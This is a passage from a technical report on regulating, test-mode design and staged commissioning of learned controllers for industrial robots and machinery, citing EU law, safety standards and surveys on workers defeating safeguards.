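A finished guide would not bind anyone either. The Commission told the expert group that the guide is purely supportive. At the same meeting, during a discussion of seat belts, national representatives warned that courts would follow the legal text whatever the guide suggested.

Industry groups asked the Commission to postpone the assessment of AI machinery by notified bodies. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) strongly opposed this, arguing that AI safety functions are in Part A because they are high-risk. According to *‘Don’t Stop Me Now’*, a notice from the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, ETUC also argued that notified bodies can start work without official standards and that waiting for the guide could postpone assessment indefinitely. The guide's progress since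 then supports the point about indefinite delay. A manufacturer who has to decide now would be safer assuming that fixed models count, though this means an assessment that may turn out to be unnecessary.

### Human oversight in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI across many industries and sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission lists human oversight among those requirements, along with data governance, transparency, documentation and robustness.

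Article 14 contains the oversight requirement. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider can build in the necessary measures or specify measures for the user to put in place, and they must suit the risk, the context and the degree of autonomy. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

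- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of malfunction
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

This list suits a fast machine less well than a program that makes recommendations to someone who has time to think. The packing arm's supervisor could have a stop button, good training and a clear screen and still react after the gripper has closed. If the gripper has already broken someone's finger, the supervisor can't reverse that. The word "effectively" might mean that the supervisor must have enough time to act, but Article 14 sets no reaction time and no minimum share of errors that people must catch.

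Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Without this requirement, a manufacturer could supply every control that Article 14 calls for and the factory could still assign nobody to use them.

### How machinery left the Act's direct regime

These high-risk duties never took effect for machinery. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, they would have applied to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved that date to 2 August 2028 and removed machinery from the products to which the duties apply directly.

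It did so by moving the Machinery Regulation from one list in the AI Act to another. The Act's high-risk duties apply directly to products on the first list, but only a few of its articles apply to products on the second, and these don't include Article 14 or Article 26. Instead, the Commission must add equivalent requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the EU's lawmakers have empowered it to adopt.

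These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, as well as its articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026) gives a similar list in its notice on the change. The Commission does not have to carry over Article 26. That is understandable in a law about products, but the factory's duty to appoint a competent supervisor must then come from elsewhere, such as workplace safety law. Incident reporting will also leave a gap, because a serious incident under the AI Act involves actual harm of certain kinds. An arm that swings through empty space would still go unreported.

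The argument for the change is that manufacturers should not have to prove the same thing twice. Under two sets of rules, a manufacturer might have needed one conformity assessment for the AI component and another for the complete machine. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe, gives examples of such components, including an autonomous anti-collision device and a vision system that detects people. Two sets of rules could also conflict, whereas a machine builder can apply a single text to the arm, the guards and the software together. EUROGIP adds that the real effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

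In an article for Social Europe, ETUC argues that the AI Act already had ways to prevent duplication, and that taking machinery out creates an avoidable risk for workers. The Omnibus gives this argument some support, because it lets the Commission limit individual AI Act duties for products that stay on the first list, where the product's own law gives at least equal protection. Lawmakers could have dealt with overlaps in machinery the same way.

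ETUC gives the example of a forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to notice a pedestrian, and that keeps no record from which the driver or a safety representative could find out why. The article overstates the difference between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation when it says the Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations, since section 1.2.1 will require decision records for at least some such systems from January 2027. But those records are for the authorities, so the driver and the safety representative could still be unable to find out what went wrong. The Regulation also has no rules on training data comparable to those in the AI Act.

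ETUC also describes the time until August 2028 as a "limbo". The change of lists did not cause that wait, because the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties to the same date for products that stayed under the Act. The greater risk is that machinery will have no equivalent duties on that date if the Commission is late, whereas directly applicable duties take effect without further action. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, which reprints the new machinery provisions, shows that the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have two months to object to a delegated act and can extend that by another two. To be sure of meeting the deadline, the Commission would have to adopt the act by about the start of April 2028, which would leave manufacturers only four months to adapt to the final text.

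Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use the AI Act's official standards to show that their high-risk systems meet Annex III. ETUC argues that a standard can explain how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create protections that are not in the law. EUROGIP notes that the requirements of Annex III still apply in full in the meantime.

### Which machines will need human oversight

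The future oversight requirement will cover only AI that the Act classifies as high-risk. For machinery, AI is high-risk if it is either a safety component of the machine or a machine in itself, and if the law also requires an independent body to assess the product.

The Omnibus rewrote the definition of a safety component. The definition now covers AI whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, and any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. It excludes AI that serves only convenience, automation, performance or quality control in ways unrelated to safety. The forklift's emergency brake clearly qualifies under the present wording because its purpose is to prevent collisions, but ETUC worries that further narrowing could exclude such systems.

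The second condition is the greater obstacle because it depends on the disputed meaning of "self-evolving". If fixed models fall outside Part A, many machines with a fixed AI safety function will not need an independent assessment on that account. Their AI would then not be high-risk, so the new oversight rules would not apply to it. The Commission issued draft guidelines on the high-risk categories for comment in May 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *Feedback sought on EC guidelines for high-risk AI systems classification* (2026).

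The oversight rules probably won't apply to the packing controller under either reading. It might count as a safety component, since a wrong command from it could hurt someone. But it performs no safety function, so Part A does not cover it, and a robot arm is not otherwise on the list of machines that need an independent assessment. The oversight rules will therefore mostly apply to AI that protects people from the arm. The AI that moves the arm must still meet the general requirements of Annex III.

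### The December 2025 guidance

On 3 December 2025, CISA and eight other agencies published guidance that covers AI used to control machinery. The nine agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure such as power and water.

The agencies' main advice on supervision is to limit AI's active control of industrial equipment without a person in the loop. They distinguish this from passive systems, which only make recommendations that engineers can put through the plant's normal procedure for approving changes. The agencies warn that with active control, problems can escalate before operators notice them.

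That warning also applies to the human supervisor, who may notice too late. Where AI is updating the control logic, the agencies therefore suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state to determine when to involve a person. In the steam heater example, the learned controller might move the valve freely between 20% and 70% open (these figures are invented). An operator would decide what to do if the controller requested a position outside that range or if two temperature sensors disagreed, and would be needed only in those cases.

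The agencies also want every AI-enabled process to have a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should set thresholds for switching back, for example when the AI's performance drops below an agreed level, and should negotiate the right to disable AI features in equipment they buy. A manual fallback works only if staff can still run the process by hand, and the agencies warn that heavy reliance on AI can erode that skill. They recommend that staff practise checking the AI's output against vibration and temperature readings, among other evidence, and against their own senses.

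The agencies advise against letting large language models make safety decisions, but they don't rule out other uses. A model can choose which bag the packing arm should lift next without making a safety decision, as long as a separate system stops the arm to protect people. The model would be making a safety decision if it also judged whether anyone's hands were in the bin.

The guidance relies more on people than the Machinery Regulation does. It treats operators as able to provide context and to detect and correct the AI's errors, while section 1.2.1 of the Regulation requires manufacturers to ensure that foreseeable human errors do no harm. A plant can follow both by letting people make the decisions they have time for and using equipment for urgent protection.

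### The United States and Japan

US federal workplace rules mostly bind the employer, not the machine's manufacturer. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has long regulated robots through its general rules on machinery. The most relevant is the standard on hazardous energy, often called lockout/tagout, which applies when a machine could start unexpectedly and injure someone servicing or maintaining it. Workers generally have to disconnect the machine from its energy sources and lock it off. Using a push button, selector switch or similar control device does not count as disconnection. A technician repairing the packing arm therefore can't rely on a stop command to the controller, whether or not that controller is learned.

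A separate OSHA standard requires plants with large quantities of highly hazardous chemicals to have written procedures for managing changes to technology and equipment. An employer who lets a learned controller operate a valve in such a plant would normally have to assess the effect on safety, update the operating procedures and train the affected staff before startup.

Japan's Ordinance on Industrial Safety and Health has rules specifically for industrial robots. If contact with a robot in normal operation could endanger workers, the employer must put up a fence or take other measures. Since 2013, the labour ministry has accepted work without a fence where a risk assessment shows that contact would not be dangerous. When a worker teaches a robot within reach of its arm, the employer must set rules for matters such as the arm's speed and restarting after a fault, and must mark the start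 switch so that nobody else operates it. The worker or a colleague keeping watch must be able to stop the robot immediately.

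## What does a separate test mode do, and how is it built?

Japan's rules for teaching a robot cover work that a person does within reach of the arm while its motors can still move it, a situation that should hardly ever arise in production. A test mode makes this work safer by letting the person move the machine slowly, a little at a time. It limits which commands reach the actuators and how fast they can act, but it does not improve the commands a learned controller gives. A well-built test mode also stops leftovers from testing carrying over into production.

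### Why one mode is not enough

In production, distance is people's main protection from the packing arm. Suppose its cell has a fence, a gate that stops the arm when opened, and a scanner over the bin. To find out why the gripper keeps dropping bags, a technician may have to watch from close up, inside the fence with the gate open. The technician also expects the arm to malfunction, since that is the reason for the visit.

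DGUV's *Trial operation of machines and assemblies of machinery* (2019) lists some less obvious dangers. Crews testing a new machine are often tired and short of time, several teams may be working on it at once, and some safeguards may not work yet. People also frequently overlook the risk that a part will start unexpectedly.

Production rules don't suit this work, because a technician can't see the fault if the arm moves only with the gate closed. But if the arm runs at full speed with the gate open, one unwanted command could break a wrist. A test mode lets the technician work close to the moving arm by keeping it slow and under their direct control. It is better to avoid the need for one. The European Union's Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to put adjustment points outside danger zones and make maintenance possible at standstill. It refers them to its rules on operating modes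 only where that is technically impossible.

### What section 1.2.5 requires

Section 1.2.5 of Annex III, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers machines with several modes that need different protective measures or working procedures. Such a machine must have a selector that locks in each position. Each position must be clearly identifiable and correspond to one mode. The selected mode overrides everything except the emergency stop.

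The lock matters most to the person inside the fence. A technician who turns the selector to manual and carries the key into the cell knows that nobody can switch the arm to automatic without another key. Manufacturers may replace the selector with another method that restricts certain functions to certain operators, such as access codes. Codes don't automatically give the same protection, because a colleague with their own valid code might change the mode while the technician is still inside.

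If the machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device off, the selector must do four things simultaneously:

- disable all other modes
- let hazardous functions run only while someone holds a control
- let them run only under reduced risk, without hazards from linked sequences
- prevent anyone from setting off a hazardous function by acting on a sensor, deliberately or by accident.

The last two conditions are hard for a learned controller to meet. A batch of eight joint targets is a linked sequence, so one button press could start 0.8 seconds of movement. The controller also moves the arm in response to camera images, so a technician who leans into view is acting on a sensor. Even if the technician has to hold a control for the arm to move, the image still determines where the arm goes, and the gripper could move toward a sleeve. A manufacturer could argue that the held control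 solves the sensor problem, because the camera alone can no longer start a movement. A simple design avoids this argument by disconnecting the learned controller from the motors whenever the gate is open.

If a machine can't meet all four conditions at once, the selector must activate other measures that ensure a safe zone for the person intervening. A fixed screen between the technician and the arm might do this. The operator must also be able to control the parts they are working on from the adjustment point, so a technician adjusting the gripper should not have to give instructions to a colleague at a desk.

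### The enabling switch

An enabling switch is the usual way to make movement depend on a person. It is often built into the teach pendant, the handheld unit for moving a robot manually. Pressing the switch allows a separate control to start the arm but does not start it by itself, and releasing the switch stops the arm.

*Control functions*, an explanation by the safety component maker Leuze, describes switches with two and three positions. With the three-position type, the arm can move only while the technician holds the switch halfway. Letting go or squeezing harder stops it. The third position is useful because a frightened person may clench a hand instead of opening it. When the hand relaxes, the switch passes through the middle again, but the arm must not move until the technician has released the switch fully and pressed it halfway again.

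Someone can defeat an enabling switch by taping it down. Leuze recommends a design that requires the user to release the switch before each new machine cycle, so that a taped switch permits one cycle at most. For particularly dangerous work, DGUV suggests posting a second person outside the restricted area with another enabling switch and an emergency stop. This helps if the technician freezes or can't see the moving part, though the second person also needs time to react.

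### How slow and how reliable

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO (2025) reissued in February 2025 with new requirements for modes. It covers automatic operation and manual operation at reduced or high speed, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, a summary by the US standards institute ANSI. Reduced speed means at most 250 millimetres a second.

Suppose a technician takes half a second to release the enabling switch, and the arm keeps its speed for another tenth of a second before stopping. At 250 millimetres a second, the gripper travels 150 millimetres in that time. Under the joint limit of 2 radians a second mentioned earlier, the gripper on an arm reaching 0.8 metres could move at 1.6 metres a second and travel almost a metre in the same time. A test mode therefore has to limit the gripper's speed through space as well as the speed of each joint.

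A stopping distance of 150 millimetres is still too long if a hand is between the gripper and the side of the bin. DGUV gives 250 millimetres a second as an example speed where nothing can crush or shear, but only 33 where something can. Leuze also uses 33 for setup work on machines in general. At that speed, the arm would travel 20 millimetres before stopping. However, a half-metre move would take 15 seconds instead of two, which gives people a reason to work around the limit.

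The devices that enforce these limits can fail too. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of standards committees, lists default reliability levels from part 2 of the standard:

| Safety function | Default level |
|---|---|
| Enabling function | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Reduced speed | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Protective stop | PL d or SIL 2 |
| Emergency stop | PL c or SIL 1 |

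PL (performance level) and SIL (safety integrity level) are two scales for the reliability of safety functions. PL d means less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation, and PL c means fewer than three. The emergency stop can have a lower level than the enabling switch and the speed limit because it is a backup, while they are the technician's main protection when the gate is open.

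The illustrative controller that made one bad decision in a million produced 0.036 unwanted commands an hour, which is 36,000 times the upper limit for PL d. The comparison is rough, since performance levels mostly concern equipment failures and many unwanted commands are harmless, but it shows why nobody should rely on a learned controller to limit the robot's speed. KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024), an interview with two of the control maker's safety specialists a year before the standard was published, reports that the new edition requires safe monitoring of the speed of Class II robots in this mode. Almost all industrial robots are in Class II, since Class I is limited to very weak ones that pose no significant hazard.

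Designers may depart from the default levels if they carry out a more extensive risk assessment. IBF Solutions describes the annex containing the levels as informative, but ISO's (2025) contents list for part 2 marks it as normative, so a manufacturer would be unwise to treat the levels as optional. The EU listed both parts as official standards under the 2006 directive on 7 September 2026, but that listing does not by itself establish whether a robot that meets them also conforms to the Machinery Regulation.

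### A test mode that ends by itself

A test mode can be designed so that it does not stay on longer than needed. SEW-Eurodrive's *Test mode* describes an example for one of the company's motor drives, which engineers use to check whether the drive's safety functions react when a motor fails to stop or stay still as it should. The mode suppresses the drive's basic control, and a light, the setup software and the data link to the safety controller all indicate that it is active.

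The test mode ends after five minutes, even if the engineer forgets about it. It also ends if the drive reacts to a fault or someone starts changing the safety settings. The input signal must change from 0 to 1 again to restart it, so a button stuck at 1 can't keep renewing the mode.

A five-minute limit would be too short for retraining a packing controller, and people are more likely to bypass a limit that constantly interrupts their work. When the time runs out, the packing arm should stop and stay stopped, because a technician might still be inside the fence.

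### A test mode for the packing arm

One design separates testing into three modes. In Simulation, engineers train the controller or feed it recorded images while the motors are off. In Manual, a technician moves the arm with the pendant. In Trial, the learned controller moves the real arm with nobody in the cell. Each mode needs its own selector position because section 1.2.5 allows only one mode per position.

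| State | Gate | What can move the arm | Highest speed | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill | Open or closed | Nothing | 0 | Locked |
| Simulation | Open or closed | Nothing | 0 | May learn, take new settings and receive simulated inputs |
| Manual | Open or closed | A technician holding the enabling switch | 250 mm/s, or 33 mm/s where the arm could crush a hand | Disconnected from the motors |
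| Trial | Closed, cell empty | The learned controller, while a technician outside holds a button | 250 mm/s | Locked test version |
| Automatic | Closed, cell empty | The learned controller | Production speed | Locked approved version |

A separate safety controller, which does no learning, permits these changes and no others:

| Change | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Any other state to Standstill | None. The selector, an emergency stop, a fault or a time limit can trigger it |
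| Standstill to Simulation | Key in place; motors confirmed off |
| Standstill to Manual | Key in place; enabling switch fully released |
| Standstill to Trial | Key in place; gate closed; cell checked; simulated inputs disconnected; test version locked |
| Standstill to Automatic | Everything required for Trial, with the approved version in place of the test version; a separate press of the start button outside the fence |

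Five states could have 20 direct changes between them, since each could lead to four others. This design permits only eight, four into Standstill and four out of it. The machine can't make the other 12, including Manual to Automatic, without stopping in between. The reduction grows with the number of states, because *n* states have *n*(*n* − 1) possible direct changes but need only 2(*n* − 1) if all of them pass through Standstill. Twenty changes are also few enough for engineers to try each one, permitted or not, and see whether the safety controller reacts correctly, whereas the learned controller could receive far too many different images for anyone to test them all.

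A serious limitation of Trial is that its results may not hold at full speed. A controller trained at production speed learned from images in which the arm kept up with its targets. At 250 millimetres a second, the arm may lag behind, so the controller receives images unlike those in its training data. It may fail in Trial because of a problem that doesn't occur at full speed, or pass even though it would overshoot at full speed. Engineers will eventually need a full-speed trial, a sixth state with its own selector position, as part of the staged tests before production. DGUV accepts that such runs may require people to watch from inside the restricted area. They must then stay in a protected spot with an emergency stop and a control that they have to keep holding there, so they can't move closer while the machine runs.

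### What a learned controller adds

A conventional robot needs most of these states too. Learned control adds several things that can leak from testing into production.

**Learning and settings.** The packing controller may change only in Simulation, when the motors are off. If engineers want it to learn from real grasps, they can record them in Trial, stop the arm and then train on the recordings. This is slower than learning during each grasp, but it keeps the controller the same throughout a trial. The rule also has to cover settings outside the network, because lowering the confidence threshold for closing the gripper from 99% to 90%, for example, changes the arm's behaviour even though the network stays the same.

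In Simulation, an engineer might play back images of a full bin to see which bag the controller would choose. If the playback continued after the switch to Automatic, the arm would reach for bags that weren't there and the controller might miss a glove in the real bin. The safety controller should therefore disconnect the playback when the machine leaves Simulation, rather than rely on the engineer to close a program. It can also check that each new image carries a current time and the next number in sequence. A recording would normally fail that check, but a program that stamps old images with new times would pass, so the physical or logical disconnection matters more. Nobody should be able to simulate the signals from the gate or the bin scanner while the motors have power.

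Every time the arm stops, the controller has to discard any unused joint targets, along with any memory of earlier images that could affect its next decision. For example, a technician running a trial might release the button with five of eight targets left, walk in to move a bag, come back out 20 seconds later and press the button again. If the arm resumes where it left off, it moves based on images more than 20 seconds old.

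To check the model version, the machine can calculate a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if any of the model's millions of numbers changes. Before the machine enters Automatic, the safety controller compares this fingerprint with the one that engineers approved. The same check should cover the camera calibration, thresholds and surrounding software. A match shows that nothing has changed since approval, but it can't show that the approved version works well.

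Section 1.1.9 of Annex III gives this partial legal support. The machine must identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, make that information easily accessible at all times and collect evidence of changes to software or settings. It is debatable whether the packing model counts as software needed for safe operation if a conventional scanner protects people. Including the model takes little effort and helps an investigator work out which version was controlling the arm when it swung.

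Although the Regulation makes an exception for automatic restarts, the arm should not start as soon as testing ends, because a technician may still be in the cell. Under section 1.2.2, the operator must be able to make sure from the control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a warning and leave people time to get out or prevent the start. In the packing cell, turning the selector therefore only prepares for production, and a person who has checked the cell then presses start.

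### Mistaking the active mode

Even a sound set of states can fail if the technician is wrong about which one is active. The best evidence comes from cars. *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* (van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Dutch research organisation TNO, defines mode confusion as a mismatch between a user's mental model of a system and reality. A person may misread what the system is doing, misunderstand how it works or fail to see what its behaviour means for safety.

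Their review includes three road studies of the Tesla Model S. In one, a researcher logged six months of driving the car, and mode confusion was the most frequent problem. The lever for cruise control and automatic steering sat directly below the turn signal, so the car sometimes sped up when the driver meant to change lanes. Another study found frequent confusion among drivers who were alert and motivated to stay in control. In the third, some people believed the car was steering itself when it was only controlling its speed, or doing neither. They often found out when a researcher told them or the car behaved unexpectedly. None of the confusions in these studies led to a hazardous event.

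The TNO team also drove a BMW 740d near Düsseldorf. During one test, the car was driving itself in slow traffic when the vehicles ahead pulled away and it prompted the driver to take over. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor, but the car didn't respond because it hadn't detected a firm grip on the steering wheel. This behavior was confusing, even though it complied with the international rules for such systems. The researchers suggest that the car could have displayed what was missing.

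In a second test, the car indicated that hands-free driving was ready and switched to it when the driver let go of the wheel. From the owner's manual, the researchers had expected it to begin automatically once conditions were right. The packing arm's selector prevents an ordinary hand movement like this from changing the mode, because every mode change requires a separate, deliberate act.

These were a few drives meant to try out a method, so they can't show how often drivers, let alone robot technicians, get confused. The method transfers well, though. The researchers draw every state and transition, then trace whether each piece of information leaves the machine, reaches the person and makes sense to them. They do the same for commands in the other direction. For the packing arm, engineers could ask what a technician sees when the time limit ends Manual. If the arm just stops responding,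 the technician may blame a fault and reach in to check the gripper without noticing that the state has changed. In this design the mistake is harmless, because the new state is Standstill and the key is still in the technician's pocket.

### Safeguards that stay defeated

The conditions in the tables are only as reliable as the signals they depend on. If someone fixes a spare actuator, the matching piece normally mounted on the gate, into the gate switch, the safety controller registers a closed gate even when the gate is open. It would then permit Trial or Automatic with a technician inside.

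Such tricks are common. DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in February 2024, reports a survey of 839 people between 2020 and 2022, most of them workplace safety professionals. On average, they estimated that safeguards were defeated on 27.2% of machines, temporarily for particular tasks on 17.2% and permanently on 10%. Of the respondents, 45.4% said that people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards such as gates, while 14.9% said so of protective devices such as light barriers.

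The answers are estimates, not inspection results, and the institute recruited people through trade fairs, safety seminars, journals and social media, so people concerned about the problem may have been more likely to respond. It is also hard to tell whether bypassing has become less common. *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues, 2006), the earlier German study, surveyed about 1,000 experts and examined about 200 machines in detail. DGUV reported the result as at least 37% of stationary industrial machines, KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) gives 37% of protective devices, and the 2024 report refers to more than a third of the safeguards on metalworking machines. If the last description is right, the closest recent figure is 39.6% of machines in wood and metal companies, which shows no sign of a fall. Most respondents in the later survey nevertheless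 believed that bypassing had declined over the previous ten years.

Respondents said that people most often defeated safeguards for troubleshooting (63.3%), setup and adjustment (52.1%) and repair (51.1%), which are the jobs a test mode is meant for. DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) says that the cause is often the lack of a suitable mode for necessary manual work. People also defeat safeguards on machines that have a mode that is safe in theory but hinders the work. A task's rarity makes little difference, because the person who bypasses a switch for it may never undo the bypass.

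A badly designed test mode can therefore make people less safe than one would expect from the tables. If the packing arm is limited to 33 millimetres a second everywhere, a technician with 20 grasps to check may well close the gate switch by hand and run the arm in Automatic. Using that speed only where the arm could crush someone makes this less tempting.

Customers may also learn to defeat safeguards from the people who install their machines. About one in five respondents (21.3%) had seen a manufacturer's staff defeat safeguards at the customer's site, most often during installation, test operation and first commissioning. In several cases, fitters had explained how to do it or delivered the machine with substitute actuators. Learned controllers may make this worse, because developers who return for every round of retraining have more opportunities to defeat safeguards.

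Half of the respondents (50.7%) reported a case in which a superior knew that a safeguard had been defeated. Where managers tolerated the practice, at least in some circumstances, respondents put the share of affected machines at 33%, compared with 22.9% elsewhere, and the accident rate was about twice as high. The same people reported the tolerance, the share of machines and the accidents, so this is weaker evidence than accident records would be. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022), a news item about the same survey, puts the resulting injuries at about 10,000 a year, while DGUV's 2021 guidance says only that there are probably several thousand accidents. A German court sentenced a company's management to prison and a fine for tolerating a bypass after a death at a glass-grinding machine without its light barrier.

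Some bypasses can be detected. If the packing arm stops for a dozen jams in a shift but the gate switch registers no openings, either someone cleared the jams from outside or the switch is giving a false reading. The safety controller could block Automatic until the switch registers the gate opening and closing. That would detect a spare actuator fixed in the switch, but not one that a technician removes for the check and then puts back.

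### Production in test mode

People can also misuse a test mode without altering any safeguards. Suppose a supplier changes the bags, and the approved controller keeps dropping them, but a newer version handles them well in Trial. A supervisor with boxes to ship could put a weight on the hold-to-run button and leave the cell packing slowly in Trial overnight. Production would then depend on an unapproved version, with nobody holding the button.

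Low speed discourages this when the machine could otherwise run faster, but not when it would otherwise sit idle. The packing cell can make this harder by keeping the outgoing conveyor off in Trial and ending each trial after a set number of grasps. Requiring the technician to release the button and press it again before each grasp would also defeat the weight.

If the need keeps coming back, another proper mode is probably the better answer. DGUV recommends special modes where the standard ones don't cover the work, and Leuze describes one for processing that a person has to control by hand, with an enabling button, limited functions and a top speed of 83 millimetres a second. Owners of older machines can add a mode too. According to DGUV's 2021 guidance, written under the old directive, a retrofit that lowers the risk generally does not count as a substantial modification, so adding a safe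 mode for technicians would not by itself give the factory a manufacturer's legal duties.

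## How is a learned controller tested before it may run the machine?

A test mode protects people during testing, but engineers must also decide which tests a learned controller has to pass, and in what order. They usually test it in stages, which together make up commissioning. The controller starts on a simulated machine, where a bad command can't hurt anyone, and gets more influence over the real machine at each later stage.

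### Six stages

Learned controllers are tested in a similar order across industries. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook on controllers that learn by trial and error, puts tests on recorded and simulated scenarios first. Engineers then run the controller in shadow operation, recording its commands on live data without carrying them out. Next, the controller does a small share of the real work, and it takes over fully only after engineers have tested the monitoring and the return to the old controller. CISA and its partners also advise plants to begin on dedicated test equipment, move to more realistic setups with real hardware, and use the production system last.

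For the packing arm, the stages might look like this:

| Stage | Question | Evidence needed to move on | Condition for going back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Can the controller do the task, and what does it do in rare or dangerous scenes? | It passes a fixed set of ordinary and difficult scenes, and the simulator agrees with measurements from the real cell | The simulator proves wrong about something that affects the commands |
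| Real control hardware, simulated arm | Do commands arrive on time, and does the arm stop when a part fails? | No late commands under the heaviest load; every deliberate fault ends in standstill | A late command or a fault that doesn't stop the arm |
| Shadow operation | What would the controller have done on the real line? | Engineers can explain every serious disagreement with the current controller, across all products and shifts | A command that would have been dangerous |
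| Advisory operation | Do its choices work when a person approves each pick? | Technicians approve nearly all picks unchanged, and the results match the predictions | A rejected pick that reveals an untested problem |
| Closed-loop operation within narrow limits | Does it stay stable when its own commands shape what it sees next? | An agreed number of picks without an unwanted action | Any unwanted action, or conditions outside the limits |
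| Full operation | Does it keep working as conditions change? | Monitoring continues for as long as the arm runs | Performance below an agreed level, or a change to the model, product or equipment |

No stage of testing can replace the others. *AI Sandboxes* (2026), a framework for testing AI systems in contained settings, notes, for example, that a simulation can't show how fast a hardware relay responds, and that a software timing error can't be recovered from a trial on the real machine if nobody logged it.

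Going back can mean that the machine returns to its old controller within a second or that the engineers return to simulation for a month, and often it should mean both. Neither undoes physical harm. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring earlier software does not repair a damaged object.

### Simulation and real control hardware

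In simulation, engineers can put a glove in the packing arm's bin thousands of times and repeat any failure exactly. But the controller may depend on something the simulator gets wrong.

A heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt, Germany, shows how much this can matter. Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, describe a learned controller that decided every three minutes which gas-fired units to run and whether to charge or discharge a heat store. They compared it with the factory's hand-written rules:

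| | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (degrees) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |

The learned controller outperformed the other controller on both measures in simulation but did worse than it on both in the real plant. Engineers had calibrated the simulator with plant data, and over two days its energy totals were within about 6% of the measured ones. But some calibrated values ended up at the edge of their permitted range, which suggested that the model or the measurements were inaccurate. The real-plant comparison covered only three days per controller, with different starting conditions, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain. It still shows that a simulator can get energy totals nearly right and misjudge which controller is better.

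Engineers can check for this by comparing simulated and real runs under matched conditions. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), researchers first used a simulation to find conditions in which a real vehicle could safely attempt a stunt, then drove the vehicle and compared the results. The shape of its path matched the simulation directly, but its turning rate matched only after they corrected for speed, because the real vehicle peaked at 5.6 metres a second and the simulated one at 12.8. The comparison also exposed a defect that was not apparent from either set of data alone.

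A simulated improvement can also come from an unfair comparison. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026), a proposal for keeping scientific judgement in work done with AI, describes a hypothetical team whose AI-designed robot controller follows a path more accurately than the existing one in simulation. The team checks the simulated sensor noise against real sensors but has not yet re-tuned the existing controller for the same task, so it defers deciding whether the new one is ready. A learned packing controller could likewise seem better than an existing program because that program was last adjusted for a different bag.

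The next stage connects the real control computer, network and safety controller to a simulated arm, a setup engineers call hardware in the loop. It can reveal timing faults that don't appear in a pure simulation. For example, the robot arm described earlier computes ten joint targets at a time but carries out only eight before switching to a new batch. If the new batch is late, the two spare targets could cover 0.2 seconds. Engineers can deliberately slow the network and see what commands the software sends once those targets run out. They can also unplug a camera or crash the model's program, and repeat each fault until they know the arm would stop.

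### Shadow operation and its blind spot

In shadow operation, the learned controller receives live images from the packing line while the old controller moves the arm. If a glove lands in the bin and the learned controller commands a grasp, the system logs the unwanted command but the arm does not carry it out, so nobody is harmed. Shadow operation also exposes the learned controller to dirt, glare and odd bags that the simulator's designers may not have thought of.

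A shadow stage needs a clear condition for ending. *BALLAST* (2026) proposes one for a security system that keeps changing an industrial plant's configuration to make attacks harder. The system relies on a model of the plant that learns from live sensor data, though it isn't itself a learned controller. It only observes for 14 days. It may start making changes once the model's tracking error has stayed below a set threshold for seven days in a row.

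However long shadow operation lasts, it never exposes the controller to the situations that its own commands would have created. Suppose the learned packing controller aims each grasp a centimetre too far left. If it were running the line, it would knock over the pile, and the next image would show scattered bags. In shadow operation, the old controller lifts the bag cleanly, so the next image shows a tidy pile. The log contains only a series of small, separate disagreements between the two controllers.

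A controller can also be unstable without any single command looking wrong. The arm described earlier, which corrected the whole visible error using images one step old, swung back and forth forever. Put the same controller in shadow behind one that halves the error at each step. The arm's distance from its target runs

10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, …

and the shadow controller asks for corrections of 10, 5 and 2.5 millimetres, each one step late. They all point towards the target and keep shrinking, so an engineer reading the log would see a slightly slow controller. The swinging starts only when its own commands move the arm.

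Tests on recorded data have the same limitation. *Online Learning Control Strategies for Industrial Processes* (2025) describes an "advisor mode" that runs a controller on data from a past production batch. At every step the controller receives the state the plant actually reached, so its recommendation has no effect on the next state. The method can predict what the recommendation would have done, but that prediction depends on a model of the process.

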